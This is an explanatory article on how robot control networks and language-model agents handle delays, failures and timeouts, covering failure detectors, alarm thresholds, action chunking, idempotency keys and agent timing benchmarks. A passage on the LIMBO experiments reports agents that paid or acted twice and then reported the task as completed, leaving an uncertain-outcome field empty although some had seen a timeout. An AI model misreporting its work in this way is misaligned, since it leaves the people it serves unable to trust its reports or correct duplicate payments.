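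A timeout makes more sense at a dark traffic light, because the car's sensors keep supplying new information about the intersection and each minute of waiting adds to congestion. If no answer has come after, say, 30 seconds, the car could cross when its sensors show a clear gap, or move to the curb if they don't.

On a freeway the car has much less time to get an answer to a query. At 65 mph it travels about 290 metres during a 10-second wait, so it has to send the query well before the closure or slow down as soon as it is uncertain.

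## Learned robot policies that detect their own failures

A vision-language-action model (VLA) gives other programs much less to check than Uber's and Cruise's software, which produced labels and predicted paths. A VLA is a neural network that takes camera images, the robot's current position and an instruction such as "put the lid on the pot", and returns the next movements of the arm and gripper, but no status. If the robot misses the lid, the network may continue with the placing movement although the gripper is empty.

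A behavior tree could run such a network in a leaf that returns Running until a timeout. If the task went wrong in the first few seconds, the robot would still continue until the time limit. To stop earlier, the leaf needs another component that checks whether the run is going wrong.

### A failure score from inside the network

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) presents a failure detector that uses a VLA's internal features, the numbers the network computes just before it produces a movement. In one set of simulated tasks, the features of failing runs gathered in the same region, whatever the task. A second, much smaller network turns the features into a failure score, and it comes in two versions. SAFE-MLP rates each moment between 0 and 1 and adds up the ratings over the run, while SAFE-LSTM has a memory and gives a single score between 0 and 1. Either version adds less than a millisecond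 to the VLA's computing time.

The detector learns from successful and failed runs, and nobody has to mark when a run went wrong. For the real-world test, Gu and colleagues used a Franka robot arm and 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, putting a marker in a cup and unfolding a cloth. They collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task, trained the detector on ten tasks and kept the other three for testing.

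The next table compares SAFE with four of the alternatives tested in the SAFE paper. Each figure is the percentage of pairs of one failed and one successful run in which the failed run got the higher score. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 87% | 64% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 77% | 59% |
| Distance from the features of earlier runs | 80% | 60% |
| Learned novelty detector (LogpZO) | 64% | 52% |
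| Highest uncertainty in the network's output | 59% | 54% |
| Disagreement between successive plans | 45% | 38% |

SAFE-MLP did well on familiar tasks, but its lead on new ones was small. The results are averages over five random choices of the three new tasks, and SAFE-MLP's result had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points across those choices. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more diverse than the simulated ones, so their failures had less in common.

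Such comparisons can easily go wrong because failed runs tend to last longer. One of the simulators stops a run as soon as the task is complete but lets failed runs continue to the time limit, so a detector that only counted elapsed time would look perfect. Gu and colleagues corrected for this by scoring all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one. On the real robot, all runs of a task were the same length.

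SAFE's training treats every step of a failed run as a failure, including the good steps before anything went wrong. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by requiring only that the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest score in a successful one, and that scores in a failed run be higher after their steepest rise than before it. The detector was tested on a real xArm 6 robot and judged by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. On two sets of new tasks it reached 91% and 97%, compared with 80% and 88% for SAFE-MLP.

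Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, need no failed runs for training. Their probe, a simple weighted sum of a VLA's internal features, estimates how much of the task remains. The failure score is the robot's lag behind a typical successful run:

```
expected = 1 − elapsed time / average length of a successful run
score    = estimated share remaining − expected
```

If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, half the task should remain after 10 seconds. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the score is 0.3. But a robot working well at half the usual speed would still have 75% left, for a score of 0.25. The score therefore measures lateness and can't distinguish a failing robot from a slow one.

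On new tasks with a real robot, the probe scored 81% at separating failing moments from good ones, on the same kind of scale as in the table, compared with 60% for SAFE-MLP. But each task had only 20 test runs, and some results look unstable. For pouring coffee beans, the probe scored 26% when its training included that task and 84% when it didn't.

### How early the warning comes

A warning is most useful before the robot has dropped or broken something. Bhardwaj and colleagues set the detectors to raise false alarms in 5% of successful simulated runs and measured how many failures each had caught by different points in the run:

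| Detector | 25% of the run | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE-MLP | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |

At this false-alarm rate, all three detectors missed most failures in the first half of the run. Some of those failures had probably not begun yet.

Gu and colleagues asked people to watch recordings of failed runs and mark when they would have intervened. In one simulated benchmark, SAFE-MLP flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, long before the observers did. At that point the vision-language-action model had processed only the first images and the instruction, so the alarms could only reflect a difficult starting situation. In other benchmarks, the observers saw nothing wrong with some runs until time ran out. Those robots were probably doing the task correctly but too slowly, and Gu and colleagues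 expect such failures to be hard for any detector to catch.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) aims to warn before a bad movement begins. One network estimates the risk from the current camera images, and another predicts how the planned movements will change that risk. An alarm sounds if either estimate is too high. The second network's predictions do depend on the plan, since its balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67% when Liu and colleagues replaced the planned movements with those from another run of the same task.

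In the real-robot experiments by Gu and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, the robots kept going after an alarm. The results therefore show how well the alarms matched the outcomes, but not how many failures stopping would prevent.

### Setting the alarm from 19 successful runs

A failure score needs a threshold, and conformal calibration is a way to choose one from successful runs. Suppose a robot completes a task successfully 19 times, and its operators accept false alarms in 10% of successful runs. The steps are:

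1. Record the highest failure score in each run.
2. Sort the 19 values from smallest to largest.
3. Compute (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 18, rounding up if necessary.
4. Use the 18th smallest value as the threshold.

If the three largest values are 0.58, 0.66 and 0.83, the threshold is 0.66. If the robot then completes a 20th run under the same conditions, that run's highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top two, which has a probability of 2 in 20, or 10%.

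This calculation works for any failure score, whatever its distribution. But the 10% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the operators might have collected. About one set in twelve is unrepresentative enough to give a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 20%.

The number of calibration runs also limits how strict the threshold can be. With 19 runs, the lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 20, which requires setting the threshold at the largest value from those runs. With 10 runs, the lowest rate is 1 in 11, or about 9.1%. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) calibrated their detector, FIPER, on 10 runs for each of two real-robot tasks and averaged the results over tolerances from 1% to 10%. Of these tolerances, at most the 10% setting could have a strict guarantee.

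The calibration uses no failed runs, so it does not guarantee a limit on missed failures. A detector that produced random numbers would satisfy the same 10% limit on false alarms and catch only about 10% of failures.

The guarantee also doesn't give the probability that an alarm is correct. Gu and colleagues write that a score above the threshold indicates a failure "with nominal confidence" of 1 minus the tolerated rate, which would be 90% here. But suppose a robot succeeds in 98 of 100 runs, and its detector catches 70% of failures. On average, the detector will raise 9.8 false alarms and 1.4 correct ones, so only one alarm in eight is correct.

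Finally, the new run must come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. Gu and colleagues calibrated SAFE on familiar tasks and applied the threshold to new ones. The false-alarm rate exceeded the tolerated rate in three of their five benchmarks. New lighting, a different gripper or a retrained VLA could also push it above that rate, so operators should recalibrate after such changes.

### Why the threshold may change during a task

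Failure scores often rise and fall even in successful runs. They tend to be low at the start, when every run looks much the same, and higher in the middle. SAFE-MLP's score is a running total, so it can only increase. Suppose successful runs typically reach a total of 5 after 100 steps and 20 after 400. A constant threshold has to be above 20, so a run that reaches 15 after 100 steps raises no alarm, even though its score is three times the normal value for that step.

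A conformal band sets an alarm threshold for each step of a run. It follows the average score of successful runs and adds a margin wide enough for a new successful run to stay below the band from start to finish with a chosen probability. If each step's threshold is instead calculated separately, for example as the score that 90% of successful runs stay below at that step, far more than 10% of successful runs may cause an alarm at some point, because different runs may exceed the threshold at different steps.

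Römer and colleagues compared the three kinds of threshold in three simulated and two real tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape. Their method, FIPER, raises an alarm only when the camera images are unfamiliar and the robot's control network generates widely varying plans for the same situation.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs with an alarm | Average time of alarm |
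|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% of the maximum time |
| Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Separate for each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The separate thresholds caught the most failures and gave the earliest warnings, but they interrupted more than a third of the successful runs. The other two also interrupted successful runs more often than the tolerated rates of 1% to 10%. Many test runs used objects or starting positions that the calibration runs had not included.

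A threshold that depends on elapsed time can also cause errors when a robot starts late. If a person blocks the arm for 5 seconds, the detector will compare the reach for an object with the point in earlier runs when the robot was already lifting it. Liu and colleagues also tried thresholds that depend on the share of the task completed, but the program can only estimate this share during a run.

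### Continue, stop or ask

To turn the score into a decision for the program that started the task, the operators in the 19-run example could set two thresholds. The robot would pause and ask a person if the score rose above 0.66, and stop the task if it rose above 0.83. About 10% of successful runs would then lead to at least a question, and half of those would be stopped needlessly.

Like Cruise's collision labels, the three values don't record how strong the evidence was, so scores of 0.05 and 0.65 both become "continue". A score that has climbed from 0.2 to 0.65 in two seconds is probably more worrying than one that has stayed at 0.65, but a program that receives only "continue" can't distinguish the two cases. The program could keep the recent scores on the blackboard, next to the status, and use them to point a camera at the gripper or alert an operator early.

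The controller can vary some responses with the score, for example by moving more slowly as the risk rises. But it still needs thresholds for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to abandon a task, call an operator or, at each step, send the next movement to the motors. If the detector output only the raw score, every program that used it would need its own threshold.

The middle value, "ask", resembles the "unknown" of a measurement close to a boundary. It helps only if somebody answers in time, and the robot can ask too often. Römer and colleagues tested FIPER with constant thresholds and found that raising an alarm when either of its two signals was high caught 93% of failures but also set off alarms in 57% of successful runs.

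Detecting failure from a single step is also unreliable. Römer and colleagues add up the scores over a sliding window of recent steps. Without the window, one of their two signals flagged most successful runs as failures.

A single score also doesn't show why the robot failed. A robot that has frozen may need to try again, while one that is moving erratically should stop at once. *Sentinel*, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, checks for these problems separately. It detects erratic behavior by comparing successive plans, and uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the task is progressing.

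A "continue" value from any of these detectors does not mean that the task is complete. In the real-robot tests of SAFE, each run ended after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the robot had finished. A behavior tree would need to check a separate condition, such as whether the lid is on the pot, before its leaf could return Success.

### Moving while the network computes

The output of a vision-language-action model (VLA) is always slightly out of date, because the robot and its surroundings keep moving while the network computes. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports this delay for a VLA called π0.5. The robots needed a new movement command every 20 milliseconds, but the network alone took 76 milliseconds to respond.

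VLAs therefore usually produce a series of movements, called an action chunk, in each computation. In these experiments a chunk contained 50 movements, enough for one second. By default, the robot carries out the first 25, pauses while the network computes a new chunk from the latest images, and then continues. The pauses slow the robot and make its motion differ from that in the training data.

The network could instead compute the next chunk while the robot is still moving, but the new chunk may conflict with the old one. If the old chunk takes the gripper over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath, switching between them halfway causes a violent jerk, and averaging them may send the gripper into the obstacle.

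Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, makes each new chunk continue the old one. If the delay is 6 steps and the robot has carried out 25 movements since the last computation began, the program treats the new chunk like this:

| Movements in the new chunk | How the program chooses them |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | copied from the old chunk, because the robot carries them out during the computation |
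| 7 to 25 | guided by the old chunk, less and less strongly |
| 26 to 50 | newly generated |

The technique comes from programs that fill in missing parts of a picture to match the rest. It raises the network's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. Including data transfer and image processing, the total delay was 109 milliseconds for fixed robots and 139 for mobile ones. Because the next delay is unknown, the program uses the longest of the last ten as its estimate.

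Black and colleagues tested the method on six tasks with two-armed robots, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and making a bed. The 480 runs took 28 hours. They also added artificial delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds:

| Method | No added delay | 100 or 200 ms added |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time chunking | highest throughput | no measurable loss |
| Pausing between chunks | lower throughput | throughput falls steadily as the delay grows |
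| Averaging overlapping chunks | lower throughput | shaking triggers the robot's protective stop |

Throughput is the share of the task completed per unit of time, so it combines speed and success. With 200 milliseconds of added delay, a robot that pauses between chunks stands still for more than a third of the time. But real-time chunking also completed tasks sooner when Black and colleagues excluded these pauses, which suggests that the robot made fewer mistakes. It had a large advantage in the final score for lighting the candle, the only task that allowed no second attempt. In 12 simulated tasks, with 2,048 runs for each measurement, its success rate also fell least as the delay increased.

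*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) trains the network in advance to handle delays, so the method adds no computing time while the robot runs. It can also be combined with corrections made during the run, such as those in real-time chunking.

Smooth motion doesn't guarantee a fast reaction. According to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), real-time chunking limits the reaction time to the length of one computation, typically 50 to 70 milliseconds, instead of the full second that a chunk lasts. But in Black and colleagues' real-world tests, a new computation began only once every 25 movements, or every half second. If an object slipped just after the cameras took their images, the robot would react about 0.6 seconds later.

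The same interval affects failure detectors that use a VLA's internal features, because the features change only when the network runs. Liu and colleagues' image-based detector takes about 10 milliseconds and doesn't need the VLA, so it can check the scene between runs of the VLA. FIPER has to generate many alternative plans, and each check took 225 milliseconds in their test, including 67 for the VLA itself. The vision-language monitor that Park and colleagues tested needed 2.3 seconds per judgment, during which a gripper moving at 20 centimetres per second travels almost half a metre.

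When an alarm arrives, the robot may still have half a second of movements waiting in the current chunk, so a stop command has to cancel them immediately instead of waiting for the next chunk. The program also needs a rule for what to do when computing the next chunk takes too long. If 25 movements are left when the computation begins, the robot runs out of instructions after half a second.

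## Language-model agents whose tool calls are slow or lost

Like a robot, a language-model agent that pays bills or books travel acts in a world that changes while it computes. It acts through tools, which are functions that other programs run for it. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, such as `pay(invoice=2041, amount=400)`. A surrounding program, called the harness, sends the request, waits for the reply and adds it to the text the model reads next. The model then calls another tool or ends the task.

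In the simplest harnesses, a tool call blocks the agent as the 4-second door function blocked the delivery robot. While the agent waits, emails can arrive, prices can change and other people can edit a shared calendar. The model's input shows how much time has passed only if the harness adds that information. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found significant mismatches between models' decisions to call tools and people's sense of elapsed time.

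### A payment that times out

Suppose an agent is paying a $400 invoice. It sends the request, and after 30 seconds the harness stops waiting and returns "timeout". The request may have been lost on the way, and the payment never ran. The payment may have gone through, with only the reply lost. Or the payment service may be overloaded and carry out the request a minute later.

A behavior tree would report Failure in all three cases, and a retry node would pay again. The number of payments depends on the agent's next step:

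| Next step | Never ran | Ran, reply lost | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pay again | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Check the list of payments, pay again if it's missing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Repeat the request with its original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a payment goes through but the reply is lost, the agent can avoid paying twice by checking the list of payments before it retries. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested a wrapper that does this check automatically, and it significantly reduced duplicate actions in every setting. But a request that is still running isn't in the list yet, so the agent pays again. To prevent this, the status query must also be able to return "pending".

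Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, consider a retry justified in two situations. Either the agent has proof that the first attempt ended without any effect and can't take effect later, or the service guarantees that a repeat is harmless.

An idempotency key provides that guarantee. It is an identifier that the agent or harness chooses before the first attempt and sends again with every repeat. The service handles it like this:

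```
function pay(invoice, amount, key):
    if key is new:
        record key
        make the payment and store the result
    return the stored result for key, once there is one
```

The service has to check and record the idempotency key in one indivisible step, or it could treat two requests that arrive together as new and process both. Each key must also stand for one intended payment. An agent that owes the same supplier $400 twice needs two keys, but it must reuse the original key when retrying either payment, or the service could treat the retry as a new payment. Services may also delete old keys. If a service keeps them for 24 hours, as the simulated ones in *RetryBench* do, repeating the request two days later could pay the invoice again.

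### What a timeout can establish

If a network has no upper limit on delays, a program that receives no reply from another computer can't determine whether that computer is slow or has crashed. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) studies how a group of computers can work together under these conditions. In its model, each computer has a failure detector that lists the computers it suspects have crashed. The detector can be wrong, and it can later remove a computer from the list.

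Failure detectors can be described by two properties, completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every crashed computer permanently. Accuracy limits how often it suspects working computers. A timeout provides completeness because a crashed computer stops sending messages, but it can't guarantee accuracy because the next delay may exceed any limit the programmer has chosen. A detector can extend its limit each time a suspected computer turns out to be working. If delays have an upper bound, even an unknown one, the limit eventually exceeds it and the false suspicions stop.

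Chandra and Toueg proved that the computers can agree on a decision even if their detectors make infinitely many mistakes. More than half of the computers must keep working, and there must be at least one working computer that, from some point on, no working computer suspects. In their algorithm, a false suspicion may delay the decision but never leads to conflicting decisions.

A timeout therefore justifies only actions that do no harm if the service hasn't crashed. An agent can safely retry a payment only if it reuses the same idempotency key, since otherwise it might pay twice. Even with a perfect failure detector, the agent couldn't know whether the invoice was paid, because the service may have paid it just before crashing.

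Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves a related result about single requests without keys. Suppose an agent always pays again within 5 minutes if the payment doesn't appear. If the first request takes longer than that to run, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen if the request had been lost, so it pays again, and the first request then pays too. If the agent waits longer, the first request only has to be slower to cause a double payment. If the service guarantees a maximum delay, the agent can check reliably by waiting for that delay, plus any lag before payments appear in the list, and paying again only if nothing has appeared.

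### How often agents repeat an action

Li tested nine models in LIMBO, a set of six simulated services for tasks such as billing customers, sending emails and releasing software. Across 25,930 runs, a program caused faults at chosen points and compared each result with a complete record of what the services had done. Most instructions explicitly told the agent to do everything exactly once. The table gives the share of runs in which five of the models duplicated an action:

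| Model | An immediate check could reveal the effect | Request still running | Network delivered the request twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |

In the "still running" tests, the action took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent the request. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before trying again duplicated the action. Nearly all of them were using lists that showed new entries only after a known lag, and they counted that lag from the error. With a 2-minute lag, the entry appeared 210 seconds after the request, but an agent whose request timed out after 30 seconds would have checked at 150 seconds.

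When the network delivered a request twice, the tool reported success, so the agents had no reason to check. Only a key sent with the first request could have prevented the duplicate.

In the original services, only 2 of the 11 kinds of action that needed a key accepted one. Li then made all 11 accept keys and tested four models again. Duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for requests still running and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries. None of the 432 late retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

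Waiting was a good substitute only when the delay was short and predictable. With the fixed 90-second delay, a harness that waited 2 minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours, waiting up to an hour got 84% right, and the average run took 50 minutes. With keys that the harness attached automatically, 94% of runs were right, and the average run took 1.5 minutes.

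The agents' final reports were unreliable. In the main experiment, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate, and the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them. The report form had a field for actions whose outcome was uncertain, but the agent left it empty in 80% of these runs. Some of these agents couldn't have known about the duplicate, since a double delivery looks like an ordinary success, but others had seen a timeout and could have mentioned it. LIMBO injects faults deliberately, so its figures don't show how often such duplicates occur in everyday use.

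### Task states in two agent protocols

A service that needs several minutes can avoid a timeout by returning a receipt immediately and doing the work afterwards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, supports this through an extension called Tasks. The server replies with a task identifier, and the agent's software then checks the status at intervals until it receives the result (Vaswani, 2026, *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*). The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which agents use to give tasks to one another, defines more task states than MCP. The table compares the July 2026 version of MCP with version 1.0 of A2A, using definitions from Google Cloud's *REST Resource* and a guide by the Agentic AI Foundation.

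| Situation | MCP Tasks | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| In progress | working | submitted, then working |
| Waiting for input | input_required | input required, or auth required for credentials |
| Refusal | no separate state | rejected |
| Cancellation | cancelled | canceled |
| Error | failed, or completed with an error in the result | failed |
| Unknown state | none | unspecified |
| Deadline or expiry | time-to-live, but no state for lateness | no state for either |

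Like ROS 2 actions, A2A distinguishes a task the other agent has accepted from one it has started. Its "rejected" state means the agent declined the task, so the requester can try a different agent without first looking for a fault. An MCP server has to report a refusal as some kind of error.

The word "completed" has a wider meaning in MCP than in A2A. For example, if a payment tool returns an error because the bank declined the payment, the MCP task is still "completed", and the error is in the result. "Failed" is for protocol errors. A harness that reads only the status would therefore count a declined payment as a success.

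When an agent asks to cancel an MCP task, the server confirms that it has received the request, but the task may still finish. An agent that cancels a payment and immediately pays from another account could therefore pay twice. It should keep checking the task's status until the task reaches a final state.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a task's time-to-live sets how long the server commits to keeping the task, which is 5 minutes in Vaswani's example, not how long the work may take. The protocol's draft text allows the server to discard the task afterwards, so an agent that asks too late may not learn whether the payment went through. A2A's "unspecified" means that the state is unknown or indeterminate, but it doesn't indicate whether the requester should wait, ask again or look for the effect elsewhere.

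Neither list of states handles a lost first reply. An MCP server stores the task before it sends the identifier. If that message is lost, the work continues, but the agent can't ask about it without the identifier. TinyFish's *MCP's new tasks primitive formalizes the handoff problem* pointed out this gap in the previous version. The new version also removed the command for listing tasks. The payment tool still needs an idempotency key.

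### Gaia2 and the cost of thinking

A correct action can also come too late. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from Meta that tests agents on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, calendar and taxi booking. The simulation's clock keeps running while the model generates its response. New messages can arrive during that time, but the agent does not receive them until just before its next step.

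In one of the "Time" tasks, the agent has to ask several colleagues who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within 3 minutes. A checking program compares each state-changing action with a reference solution, allowing some tolerance in the timing. If the agent needs three steps after the 3 minutes are up and thinks for 40 seconds at each, it orders the cab 2 minutes late and would fail if the tolerance were 1 minute.

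The original results, which Meta first published in September 2025, include three settings of GPT-5 that differ in how long the model thinks:

| GPT-5 setting | Tasks with many actions ("Execution") | "Time" tasks |
|---|---|---|
| minimal thinking | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| high | 69.2% | 0.0% |

Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking had the best "Time" score, at 8.5%. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock during thinking, GPT-5 (high)'s score rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, so slowness explains many of its failures. It still failed about two thirds of the tasks, some of which required several actions within a short period, while the test harness allowed only one at a time.

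Newer models can solve most of the tasks in some other parts of Gaia2. In *No Reset* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each solved at least 96% of the search tasks and 87% of the "Execution" tasks at least once in five attempts. Scores for newer models on the "Time" tasks are harder to find. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* had no entries newer than September 2025 when it was archived in June 2026, and Meta's multilingual version of Gaia2, described in *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026), leaves out the "Time" tasks.

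The most recent published "Time" scores come from October 2026. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three smaller or older models on 32 of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash solved 25% with an ordinary harness and 37.5%, or four more tasks, with a harness in which helper agents could interrupt their work to ask a coordinating agent for new instructions. It solved between 0% and 18.8% with other harnesses that divided the work among several agents.

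*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 50 other tasks, such as bidding in a live auction and steering a snake in a computer game. GPT-6 Astra did best, succeeding in 44% of the tasks in real time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 70% when the world paused for it and in 14% when it didn't.

Real-time scores also depend on how fast the provider's computers happen to run. Tang and colleagues therefore added a clock that advances by one second for every 64 tokens (pieces of text) the model generates, so 640 tokens of thinking delay an action by 10 seconds. On this clock Claude Opus 5 reached 30%, still less than half its score in the paused world. *CoworkerBench* (2026) instead counts every turn as 30 simulated seconds for every model. This makes results repeatable, and a missed deadline reflects poor planning more than slow computing. However, the clock advances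 by the same amount whether a model thinks for ten minutes or answers at once.

### Whether better models still need explicit states

Better models have almost stopped repeating actions when an immediate check could have shown whether the first attempt had worked. In LIMBO, GPT-4.1 repeated the action in 83% of such cases, although it completed only 87% of the planned runs. GPT-6 Astra never repeated the action in these cases. The newer models read the list of payments before trying again, which they could do only because the service kept such a list and let them read it.

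If the request is still running, the list doesn't contain the answer, and the agent can't infer it by reasoning. Li's proof applies to any agent that decides from what it observes, however capable. A better model can recognize that it can't determine the outcome, and ask a person or report the outcome as uncertain. GPT-6 Astra's 25% shows that models differ in how they handle such cases. But asking a person leaves the payment unresolved until somebody investigates, whereas a key lets the agent finish.

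Better models use keys more reliably. The leading models in LIMBO attached a key in 98% of the relevant runs where the service accepted one, compared with 85% for the weaker models. In *RetryBench*, the agent had the correct key but sometimes also saw an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna retried safely in only 10 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid key a "candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "alternative key string". Two stronger versions of GPT-5.6 chose correctly every time. The test covered only four software tasks, but it suggests that designers should word such fields carefully.

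Explicit information can also mislead a good model. In LIMBO, the leading models duplicated 28% to 31% of unprotected actions that they could look up in a list, but only 13% of those they couldn't. They usually asked the simulated operator when they had no list, but trusted a list even when it was out of date. When told that the harness would check before any retry, GPT-6 Sol also asked the operator less often, and its duplication rate for requests still running rose from 50% to 71%, because the harness couldn't detect those requests either.

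The model has to do more of the work when a task has a deadline. An ordinary program can run the 3-minute timer in the cab task while the model does something else, but the model has to set the timer and state what should happen when it expires. In *Words to World* (2026), agents controlled a simulated home that kept changing while they reasoned. Claude Opus 5 met all the timing requirements in 10 of 15 tasks, and OpenAI's models met them in 8. With one of the other harnesses, the agent sometimes failed because it never scheduled the later action.
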